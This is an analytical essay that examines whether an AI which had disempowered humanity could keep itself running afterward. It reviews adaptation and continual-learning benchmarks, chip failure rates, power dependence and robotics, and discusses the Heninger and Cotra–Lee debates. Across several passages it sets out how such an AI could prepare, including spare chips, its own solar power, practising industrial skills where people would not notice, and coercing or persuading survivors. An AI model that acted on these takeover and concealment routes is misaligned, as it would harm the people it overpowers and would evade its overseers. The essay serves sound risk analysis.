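Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 seems to conflict with the findings that agents lose a quarter of their successes after one change on a computer, or can't keep up with one change of rule. This is partly because the tests used different models. Neither AGNI nor AdaExploreBench included Astra, and AGNI's strongest agent, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. The size of the gaps AGNI found is therefore probably out of date.

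That can't be the whole explanation, because the tests' order of difficulty varies between models. GPT-5.5 coped with about three quarters of AGNI's changes but failed at almost everything in ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first on AdaExploreBench but scored only 35% on ARC-AGI-3. These tests seem to measure different but overlapping abilities.

One difference is what a model already knows. AGNI's agents worked on ordinary computers, which they knew a lot about, and usually had to correct one belief. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make prior knowledge almost useless. The aftermath would be closer to AGNI in this respect, since engines, bridges and hungry people would still largely match what the AI learned in training.

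The tests also differ in how clear their feedback is. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and one well-chosen move can settle what a key does. In AdaExploreBench, an agent has to disentangle several readings, and nothing prompts it to reopen a question it thinks it has settled. A familiar job encourages an agent to keep the rules it has instead of looking for new ones, as it must in an unfamiliar game.

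The strongest version of premise 4, that a system trained in one world cannot quickly learn to act in another without retraining, is therefore no longer credible. By late 2026, the best models could learn to act in small, closed, unfamiliar worlds without retraining, and with less trial and error than most people. There is better support for the narrower worry that an AI may keep relying on outdated knowledge when the signs of change are faint.

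### What an aftermath would add

ARC Prize cautions that its games have a narrow scope and fixed goals, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Most of what the games leave out would make adaptation harder for an AI. Some of it would help, because the AI would know its own goal, which players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover, and could use everything it had ever read.

The most important difference is probably how much harm a failed attempt does. GPT-5.5's success rate on the changed tasks in the table above was about 77% of its rate on the originals. Suppose an AI must overcome ten broken assumptions to get a pump delivered, and each attempt to overcome one has a 77% chance of success. With one attempt at each, it has about a 7% chance of overcoming all ten. With three independent attempts at each, the chance is about 88%. A failed command on a computer usually wastes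 a few seconds, but in the aftermath, a clumsy first offer to the people who have the pump might lead them to hide it. The attempts also might not be independent, since an AI that has misdiagnosed the problem is likely to fail again for the same reason.

Mistakes in ARC-AGI-3 have unusually minor consequences. Some of its games have an undo button, and the people who set the human baseline could restart a level whenever they liked. Each wasted action lowers the score, which penalises reckless exploration, but a fatal action lowers it no more than a harmless one. An AI could therefore score very well by trying things that it should never try where a mistake could destroy its only set of chips.

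The games also pause while the player thinks, but a data centre would keep overheating while the AI worked out what to do. The AI would usually have enough time, because it can often think through a problem in minutes and most of its problems would take days to become critical. Time pressure matters in sudden emergencies, or when the AI is so short of computing power that it thinks slowly.

Unreliable information would slow learning down more. ARC-AGI-3 always shows the AI an accurate picture of the game, but a report that a bridge is passable could be mistaken or a week old. If each report has an independent 80% chance of being right, an AI that goes by the majority of five reports will be right about 94% of the time. Even with five reports, it would be less certain than it would be after one look at the game. If the people sending the reports have agreed to mislead the AI, more reports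 from them won't help.

Hostile people are the condition least like anything in these tests. The guards in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed patrols, and the rule in AdaExploreBench changes once, whatever the agent does. Survivors would watch the AI and change their behaviour to defeat it. If it learned that they left one road unguarded at night and began to use that road, they would soon guard it. Success against a fixed puzzle is therefore weak evidence that an AI could cope with such opponents. However, frightened and scattered survivors might be poor opponents, and some might prefer to trade.

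Finally, all three tests included only tasks known to have a solution. People had completed each of the games, AGNI kept only changes that an agent could overcome, and every case in AdaExploreBench had a best action. An AI in the aftermath would have no such assurance, because even if it diagnoses the fault correctly, there may be no suitable pump within reach of the site.

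## Learning from experience over weeks and months

Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game without retraining takes hours, but the aftermath would last for months. Suppose two thirds of the freight AI's deliveries fail in the first week because roads are unsafe, depot staff lie about their stocks and drivers desert. If the AI learns from this, perhaps only a tenth will fail by the summer. If it is still making the same mistakes in June, it may run out of spare parts however well it improvises each day. Premise 4 would then be true because the AI, though it adapts each day, does not improve over time.

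Researchers call lasting improvement of this kind continual learning, provided that the system also keeps its earlier skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes one step of it as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $s$ for what the system stores outside them, such as notes, $e$ for its latest experience, and $U$ for its way of learning. An AI that keeps notes changes $s$ and leaves $\theta$ alone. It can also adjust $\theta$ slightly after each experience, or train a new model and replace $\theta$ altogether. These routes need different things:

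| | Data | Computing power | Signal of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and context | Sometimes only a few clear examples | Little more than ordinary use | The AI's own judgement of what worked |
| Updating weights during use | Hundreds of similar attempts or more | Enough to train part of the model while running it | An observed result to set against each prediction |
| Training a new model | A very large record that covers the new conditions | By far the most | Tests that show whether the new model is better |

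### Keeping notes

In the aftermath, an AI would still have most of what it needs to keep notes, as long as its chips and disks keep running. But it is unclear whether AI systems make good use of their notes.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and memory in six domains: software repair, radio monitoring, epidemiology, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. In each domain, the agent works through a series of tasks that share a hidden pattern. The database, for example, has cryptic table names and stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers this can answer later questions with fewer queries.

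A good score could come from a strong model that learns nothing, so Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its memory and once with a fresh start for every task. If the average rewards are $r_m$ with memory and $r_0$ without, and $r_{max}$ is the highest possible average, the normalised gain is

$$g = \frac{r_m - r_0}{r_{max} - r_0}$$

In the database task, an agent may make 15 queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. If it needs 12 queries on average without memory and 9 with it, memory raises its reward from 0.2 to 0.4. If the maximum reward were 1, that would be 0.2 of a possible 0.8 improvement, a gain of 25%.

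That is about what the best system achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the whole record of earlier tasks in its context, gained 25.4% on average. Systems with purpose-built memories mostly did worse than this simple arrangement, as the results for GPT-5.4 illustrate:

| GPT-5.4 with | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves relevant ones | 20.2% | $18.3 |
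| The whole record in context | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Codex, a coding agent that condenses old material | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Mem0 is an exception. It matched plain context on gain, though its absolute reward was lower, and its gain is higher on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison run at Apple with ten set-ups on ten models, also found that adding a memory system did not reliably beat the memory that an agent's software already had.

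Systems often held on to early false beliefs after feedback had shown their answers to be wrong, which is a more worrying result for the freight AI. Halfway through the database task, tables get new names and columns get new formats, so some of what the agent knows becomes false. In the aftermath, an AI might note in March that a depot is hostile and still avoid it in June, when different people run it. Sonnet with a notepad carried knowledge across such changes best but took in new facts more slowly. Plain context and Claude Code, another coding agent, adapted faster within each set of conditions.

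These sequences contain 12 to 120 tasks, so they are short compared with months of work. The models tested are also out of date. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, so evidence on newer models has to come from other tests.

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has models play an obscure card-based game ten times and take notes. Only the last two attempts count, and there are 21 objectives to reach. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing the result with that of a model that gets only two attempts. In July 2026, practice made no detectable difference or made the models worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was reaching five more objectives with practice in one set-up, and other leading models were reaching two or three more.

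Conclusions about note-keeping can evidently go out of date within three months. But extending the practice to 18 playthroughs had little effect. An outside audit of the July version found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI reports that more capable models take better notes, so this weakness may be disappearing too.

*Continual Learning Exam* gives agents 120 professional assignments with five levels each, and later levels build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of assignments. A failed level ends the assignment, and every later level counts as failed. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would therefore pass about 46% of all levels and complete 24% of assignments. *Continual Learning Exam*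 treats the best system's score as a sign that sustained learning is difficult, but the score could reflect no learning, or a lot of learning that offset the rising difficulty. The effect of feedback is more informative. When agents were told which part of a failed submission was wrong and could try again, the median system passed only 5.3 percentage points more levels.

Correct lessons can also do harm when applied in the wrong situation. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents repaired code in 12 rounds and stored skills for several families of tasks. With the same stored skills, the rule for when to retrieve them determined whether a skill useful in one family improved or damaged overall results. The freight AI might learn that one village responds well to offers of medicine, then make the same offer to another village that takes it as a threat. Another benchmark,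 AgentCL, tests whether agents can combine lessons. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), it uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning.

### Outcomes without explanations

When a lorry comes back empty, the AI knows that the trip failed but perhaps not why. Before the drastic act, a driver or depot manager would usually have told it why. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of explanation helps. Models attempted a computational problem, received some teaching, and then tried the same computation on new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems when the teaching included the answer, an explanation and working code, but only 6% when it included just the answer.

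The comparison exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because a model with working code only has to adapt it. Answers alone also helped some models. Of the problems it answered under every condition, GPT-5.4 solved 56.5% with no teaching, 73.9% after seeing one answer and 95.7% after full teaching. A stronger AI could probably infer more from each failed delivery, and it would have manuals and histories to consult, but it would still learn more slowly than it did when people explained its mistakes.

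Another part of AhaBench shows how an agent can fail by learning too slowly. The agent runs a simulated vending business for a year and goes bankrupt if it loses $500. Without mishaps, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished the year with a profit of $495, but it recovered so late that its average position over the year was a loss of $10. In a harder version with refunds, fraudulent messages, machine faults and delayed supplies, it ended close to bankruptcy. In premise 4's terms, the mishaps shortened $T_F$ while the agent was still recovering from its early mistakes. GLM 5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all five of their runs in the harder version with healthy profits, so some models could already learn fast enough for a business of this size.

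### Updating weights during use

An AI that relies on notes has to find and apply the right one each time, whereas changing its weights can build the lesson into its predictions. In *JEPA-TTT*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this with a world model for simulated control tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position. After training the model, they changed the simulation. In one case, they rotated the effect of the agent's commands, so a command that used to push in one direction now pushed in another.

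The name combines the model's type, a joint-embedding predictive architecture, with test-time training, which means updating a model while it is in use. The agent repeats the following steps:

1. It converts the camera image into a list of numbers that describes the scene. For each of many possible action sequences, it predicts how the list will change.
2. A separate scoring network rates the predicted scenes. The agent carries out the first few actions of the best sequence.
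3. It converts the new camera image into numbers and compares them with its prediction.
4. It stores the experience, draws a random batch from everything it has stored so far, and adjusts the predictor's weights slightly to reduce the errors on that batch.
5. It plans again with the updated predictor.

The adjustment works by gradient descent. For example, a predictor might have a single weight $w$, its estimate of how many centimetres a standard push moves the block. The weight starts at 10, but after the change a push moves the block only 6 centimetres. The squared error is $(w-6)^2$, and its slope at $w = 10$ is 8. If each update subtracts a tenth of the slope, $w$ falls to 9.2, then to 8.56, and after ten updates it is about 6.4. The real predictor has far more weights, but gradient descent adjusts each one the same way.

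Zhang and colleagues tested eight changes, two in each of four environments. After 500 episodes, the model's prediction error had fallen by 83% on average. The average planning score rose from 0.267 for the unchanged model to 0.678, an increase of 153%. The 0.678 score is slightly inflated because it uses each task's best result from ten evaluations. Averaged over the whole learning period, the score was 0.571.

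The model did much better when it kept what it had learned from one episode to the next. In a matched comparison, a version that kept its updated weights scored 0.729, while one that was reset to the original weights for every episode scored 0.289.

The agent can check its own predictions because the next image shows what happened. In the aftermath, an AI could do the same wherever it still had working sensors, but the experiment's other conditions would be less likely to hold. Each test involved one change, which then stayed fixed. The goal and its appearance also stayed the same, so a scoring network trained beforehand could still recognise success. After a disruption, a "delivered" message might come from someone who has stolen the goods. An AI that kept improving its predictions of such messages would get better at producing false reports of success.

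The episodes were also easy to run in large numbers, and a failed one did no lasting damage. A run of 500 episodes contained 25,000 actions in three of the environments and 150,000 in the fourth. If one delivery counts as an episode, an AI with one lorry making one trip a day needs more than 16 months to collect 500. With 20 trips a day it needs 25 days, provided the survivors' behaviour stays much the same for that long.

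### Better aim or better understanding

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop that needs much less experience. The system makes one small update each time it replans, based on its five most recent observations, and returns to its original weights after every episode. It needs a picture of the goal. In block-pushing tasks with unfamiliar shapes, these updates nearly doubled the success rate. The improvement was smaller in a maze with altered physics, because the original model already performed well there.

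*GOALPOST* (Zou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that AdaJEPA succeeds mostly by shifting its predictions for all possible plans by the same amount, rather than by learning how the new shapes respond to pushes. An update teaches the model that one push works better than another only if it changes how the predictions differ from one another.

The first kind can still alter the decision, because it has the same effect as moving the goal. If $\hat{z}$ is a predicted result, $z_g$ the goal and $\delta$ the common shift, the distance $d$ between prediction and goal satisfies

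$$d(\hat{z} + \delta,\, z_g) = d(\hat{z},\, z_g - \delta)$$

Suppose the goal is at 10 on a line, and the model predicts that three plans will move a block to 8, 11 and 14. The planner picks the second plan. If an update lowers every prediction by 3, they become 5, 8 and 11, and the planner picks the third plan. It would have made the same choice with the old predictions and a goal at 13.

On four block shapes, adaptation raised the success rate from 34.1% to 59.6%. Zou and colleagues then added only the common shift to the original model, which raised its success rate to 58% and recovered 94% of the improvement. When they removed the shift from the adapted model, its success rate fell to 33.5%. Quadrupling the learning rate made the model's predictions on new examples clearly worse but improved planning even more. Across 32 settings, adding the shift always helped, but removing it took away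 most of the improvement in only 18.

For the freight AI, such a correction might be to assume that every trip takes two days longer than forecast. After a few days of observation, that could rescue many plans, even if the AI didn't understand why the trips take longer. This weakens premise 4 in the short term, but the correction would not help the AI choose between roads. GOALPOST's conclusions do not extend to JEPA-TTT, which scores plans differently and accumulates its updates. JEPA-TTT's errors decreased on action sequences it had not trained on, which suggests that it learned something more general about the changed conditions.

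Another problem is that an AI that learns only from its own actions finds out nothing about what it never tries. If it always sends lorries by the northern road, its forecasts for that road may become excellent while it remains wrong about a safer southern one. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this by making the model's predictions slightly more optimistic about reaching the goal. When they updated only the predictor, success under changed conditions rose by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for AdaJEPA's method. In one navigation task with distorted images, though, both methods did worse than not updating the model.

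### Forgetting the old world

A network stores many skills in the same weights, so training it on something new can damage what it learned before. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. After months of learning to barter with survivors, an AI might be worse at the engineering it needs for its cooling system.

Some of this damage is less severe than it looks. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught language models a series of classification tasks. The models' answers on earlier tasks often became much worse, but a new classifier that used their internal representations could still do most of those tasks. The last layer, which turns those representations into answers, had become biased towards recent tasks.

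Kim and colleagues then retrained only that layer. This closed 96–99% of the gap to a model that had learned all the tasks together if the original training had included safeguards against forgetting, and about three quarters of it if not. To make the same repair, an AI would need examples of its old tasks, which it could store in advance.

The AI could also keep a copy of its old weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk. If the AI notices that its engineering has got worse, it can load the copy. Forgetting is therefore a weak reason to believe premise 4.

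Keeping copies of earlier weights would not solve every problem. To get a pump installed, the AI may need to combine the old model's engineering knowledge with the new model's knowledge of the survivors. The two models could consult each other, but the AI would have to recognise which one to trust on each point. Restoring old weights also helps only if the AI realises that a recent lesson was wrong, and systems that persist in false beliefs may not.

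### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call plasticity loss. A model with this problem may still speak French perfectly but be slow to learn Vietnamese. Forgetting is a separate problem, and a model that has forgotten French can relearn it if its plasticity is intact.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether language models become slower to learn as their training continues. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (fragments of text) for each language. After each cycle through the languages, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. All the models eventually became slower to learn. The two smallest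 declined after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model declined only after the seventh.

If $P$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent individual tokens, the decline begins after roughly

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.8269}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so larger models hold out longer but don't escape. Models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

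The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite earlier work that gives this some independent support. In that work, 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent sign of this after 2 trillion.

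Extrapolating much further would be unwise. For a model with a trillion parameters, over 3,000 times the size of the largest in the study, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens. The fit is imperfect even within the tested range, and nobody knows what causes the decline, so there is little reason to expect the same curve to continue. The effect was also small enough that differences between the training languages often obscured it.

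The aftermath would hardly produce enough data to cause plasticity loss. If the AI trained on 100 million new tokens a day, it would take 49 years to reach 1.8 trillion. Any serious loss would have to come from its training before the drastic act. In that case, an early copy of its weights could help again. The AI could retrain that copy on saved records, though this would take more computing power than continuing with the current model. Other remedies, such as resetting inactive units in the network, are possible, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test them on large language models.

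### Training a new model

Replacing the whole model is the slowest way to learn. In JEPA-TTT, Zhang and colleagues trained new models on 3,000 episodes from the changed environments. On six of the eight changes, updating the old model over 500 episodes worked about as well. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two kinds of model learned from differently collected data. The old model could already interpret images and predict how blocks generally move, which the new ones had to learn from scratch.

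A new general-purpose model would need a huge amount of data, and the aftermath would produce little. Survivors would publish almost nothing, and most of what happened to them would leave no record the AI could read. The AI could reuse old text, but that would teach the new model how the world worked before the disruption. Training would also use scarce computing power, and the AI could lose a data centre to a faulty model before the fault became obvious. The AI would also have to align the new model with its own goal, and the model might learn a slightly different one, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level rather than to get the coin.

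Training small models for particular jobs is much more practical. Instacart's engineers updated their stock predictor with at most ten days of data, and a freight AI could do the same for fuel use or journey times. Suppose it completes 20 trips a day and needs to estimate how often deliveries succeed. A hundred independent trips, or five days' work, would give an estimate accurate to within about 10 percentage points. An equally accurate estimate for each of 50 roads, treated separately, would take 5,000 trips, or 250 days.

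The AI could learn faster by assuming that similar roads have similar risks, and by pooling the records of failures at all its sites. More computing power would help it draw better conclusions from the same trips. None of this would make rare events happen more often. The AI may know a great deal about winters from reading, but after a full year it would have seen only one winter in which nobody cleared the roads.

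## Dependence on electricity, chips, labour and unwritten know-how

An AI would stop working if its chips lost power, even if it had learned everything it could about the aftermath. $T_F$ therefore cannot be longer than the time its machines keep running.

### Both sides can lose

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". In a post for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger accepts this for the sake of argument and considers what would happen to the AI next. He argues that making the other side lose is not enough to win, because both sides can lose.

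The AI needs electricity from a grid that people run. The grid has countless parts that break, and somebody has to manufacture replacements. The AI's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years, according to Heninger. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can do each step of making new ones. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten, and new engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience.

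One of the four objections Heninger considers is that the AI could work out how to do all this by itself. He grants that it might, but says it could not be confident without trying, so killing everyone first would mean risking its future on untested skills.

Heninger replies that if the AI tested those skills beforehand, people would notice it making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. This reply assumes that the practice would look suspicious, but if companies use AI systems to run power stations and chip factories, those systems will practise these skills as part of their normal work.

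The AI might also enslave or persuade the people who have the skills until it has learned those skills itself. Heninger thinks this is possible but hard, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, in many countries, not just a few who were easy to persuade.

The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger answers that Yudkowsky's picture assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it would have to survive to keep pursuing. An AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek control over everything. He concedes that some people commit murder-suicide, so an AI might do something similar.

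One commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that Heninger had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so had overlooked "obvious partial mitigations". One suggestion in the comments was to start with what someone with a realistic amount of influence, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, could do in advance to help an AI keep running without people.

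Readers also replied on the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI is short for transformative AI). One reply was that, in Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI able to kill everyone in an instant must already have secured its independence. The other listed ways the AI might cope. It might find a simpler way to make chips, or robots might prove easier with a superintelligence organising them. It might have enough automated industry to last for years while it learned to make repairs, or it might keep some people alive, possibly for generations.

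Enough spare chips for ten years would make an AI only partly independent of civilisation, but would give it ten years to learn. Heninger makes a good case that an unprepared AI would ruin itself, but a much weaker one that every AI would.

A LessWrong commenter also described the unprepared case, comparing it to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In the commenter's scenario, a fairly weak system imitates the villainous AI of fiction and seizes a large share of the world's computers and communications. Later it needs maintenance and tries to call the people who could provide it, but the phones don't work and nobody is there to answer.

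### A chip fleet without replacements

Published failure rates give a rough idea of how quickly a fleet of chips would shrink. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware faults caused 78% of them, or about 1.8.

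Most of these would not destroy a server. Let $f$ be the share that would disable one permanently if nobody came to repair it. If the failure rate stays constant, the fraction of servers still working after $t$ days is

$$\frac{N(t)}{N(0)} = e^{-0.0018\,f\,t}$$

| Share of hardware interruptions that disable a server for good | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
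| All | 52% | 14% | 4% |
| One in four | 85% | 61% | 44% |
| One in ten | 94% | 82% | 72% |

The top row is almost certainly too pessimistic, because a single bad server can cause several interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 of the interruptions, all involving corrupted calculations, to seven machines. But without technicians, even a faulty cable could permanently disable a server.

The failure rate is also uncertain. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster whose failure rate varied sevenfold over time. It also explains that when many GPUs work as one closely linked group, a single failure reduces what the whole group can do. Usable computing power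 can therefore fall faster than the number of working chips.

Operators normally cover failures with spare machines. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records from a supercomputer to estimate that large systems would need 5–20% extra capacity. That is enough when technicians keep returning repaired machines to service. If repairs stopped and one in four hardware interruptions disabled a server, a 20% reserve would run out in about 13 months.

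The AI would keep far more of its GPUs if a robot or a cooperative survivor could work on its servers. Suppose every hardware interruption ruins one GPU in an eight-GPU server. If the AI has to abandon the whole server each time, it has 52% of its GPUs left after a year and 4% after five. If its helper can move the seven good GPUs into other servers, it has 92% left after a year and 66% after five.

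### Why electricity would probably fail first

Chips fail one at a time, but a power cut stops all of them at once. If each of 1,000 servers has a 90% chance of lasting a year, about 900 will. But if they all get their electricity through one transformer with the same chance of lasting, there is a 10% chance that none of them will be running after a year. If the site also depends on a cooling pump, a switchboard, a control system and a fuel supply, each with the same independent chance of lasting, the probability that the site is still running after a year falls to 59%.

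In the Meta data, cooling faults caused 2 of 678 unexpected interruptions. Meta has people who maintain its cooling, so this low number doesn't show that the pump in the earlier example is a minor risk. The figures would be very different in a building that nobody had entered for six months.

The grid is even more exposed because operators must constantly match supply and demand. A drastic act could remove many customers and operators on the same day. Many power stations also need regular fuel deliveries, and backup generators run only until their tanks are empty. A data centre that relies on the public grid could therefore lose power within days or weeks, even though most of its chips would last for years.

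The AI could prepare for losing the grid by having its own solar panels and batteries, which need no fuel. They would probably support a much smaller operation, but the AI might survive. If a site used 100 megawatts and the AI could generate only one, it would have to switch off 99% of its chips. It would then have 99 spares for each chip still running, so the shortage of new chips would hardly matter for a long time.

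### Less computing power, less competence

With fewer working chips, an AI can run fewer copies of itself, compare fewer plans and do less training. Losing chips can therefore make it less competent, even if it retains everything it has learned.

Losing hardware can reduce an AI's capacity for planning and learning by a larger proportion than the hardware lost. Suppose an AI has 100 units of computing power and needs 40 to monitor its power supply, cooling and robots, leaving 60 for planning and learning. If half the hardware fails but monitoring still takes 40 units, 10 are left, a sixth of what it had before. The AI then plans its maintenance less carefully, which could lead to further losses.

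An AI would start with a lot of spare computing power, though. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. A system that lost 99% of that capacity could still run 2,000 copies, each as capable as before. Most of those copies were answering customers, whom an AI in the aftermath would no longer have to serve. If customers had used 95% of its computing power, it could lose 95% of its hardware and still have as much for its own purposes as before.

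Losing computing power might harm learning less than planning, because new experience would often be the scarcer resource in the aftermath. Frieder's game-playing agent could learn unfamiliar rules on a single graphics processor. The serious loss of competence comes later, when too little hardware is left to run a capable model, or suddenly, when the power goes off.

### Self-sufficient AI

An AI that could make its own chips, power stations and robots would escape these limits. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes this as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". It would be reached when a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, which Cotra thinks is plausible within five to ten years.

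Cotra, who works at METR, then debated the idea in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI at *Understanding AI*. They discuss AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots, which could keep increasing their own numbers with no physical or mental work from people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

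Their definition requires more than survival in the aftermath. An AI whose only goal is to keep one site running for twenty years can do without mines and chip plants if it has enough spare parts, but one whose goal is to accumulate as much computing capacity as possible, like the purchasing system with the broken pump, needs both.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Lee doubts that the hands of today's humanoid robots come close to human hands, which have many touch sensors and move very precisely. Robots can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks the main bottleneck is probably the robots' brains rather than their bodies, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without any change to their hands.

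Lee also worries about repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. To show how slowly such problems get solved, he gives the example of Starship, which makes sidewalk delivery robots. Six years earlier, it seemed to him that these robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't.

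The number of robots also matters. Lee expects that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Cotra asks whether one should simply extrapolate once production is doubling every year. If the world made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production annually, the total built would pass 10 million after ten years and 100 million in the fourteenth. The number working at any time would be much smaller if the robots wore out quickly. Production in the tenth year would be about 5 million, but if each robot lasted only a week, about 100,000 would be working at any time.

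Even very thorough automation can leave an AI dependent on people. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire someone to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or fixing it when it breaks. These leftover tasks are spread across the world, since a mine in Chile needs someone on site. Paying people to do the last 1% is a small expense in a working economy, but production could stop entirely if nobody did it in the aftermath.

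### What nobody has written down

Lee imagines that all the employees of the semiconductor industry vanish, but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to automate this work, so they may train AI systems on the knowledge Lee has in mind. Lee is less sure about the profits, because he suspects that most routine work in chip factories is already automated. Cotra also replies that future AI systems may be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experiment.

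That second reply is about $T_L$. Reading may take minutes, but a test batch of chips takes as long as the machines need to process it. If each batch took two months and the AI needed 30 rounds of changes, the work would take five years, about as long as Heninger thinks a GPU lasts. The AI could shorten this by testing many changes in parallel if it had enough machines, materials and electricity.

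For the first year or two, this know-how matters less than Heninger and Lee's examples suggest, because an AI with working chips doesn't yet need new ones. Unwritten knowledge about its own power supply would matter much sooner. Perhaps one technician knows that a certain valve sticks in cold weather but never put it in the manual. An AI that had managed the site for years might have learned this from maintenance records or by asking.

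### People as hands

Cotra also asks about a weaker milestone, in which people without special expertise do the physical work while an AI directs them through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace people completely, though he doubts people would put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people the AI would need. Cotra suggests that millions of robots and only thousands of people might be enough. Lee thinks the scattered jobs left over would require far more people, and at one point suggests tens of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI population also depends on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole production chain and track how many people it needs over time, because once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough.

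An AI might need dozens of people to survive in one data centre running on stored parts, even if expanding a whole AI civilisation took millions. But any plan that relies on people makes the AI depend on the part of the world it would have changed most. It would need to feed its helpers, protect them and keep them willing to work for the system that had wrecked their society. If it had too few robots, its success would therefore depend on how well it could predict and persuade frightened survivors.

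### Robots in late 2026

Robots have improved very quickly since Cotra and Lee's exchange. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns images and instructions into movements. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares its success rates with those of an earlier model. The rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

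A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 also used the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding in 96% of attempts and failing in one out of 25. Google did not disclose how many attempts this covered or how long they took. In a staffed factory, a worker can pick up a dropped bracket, but an AI on its own would need another robot that could cope with whatever had gone wrong.

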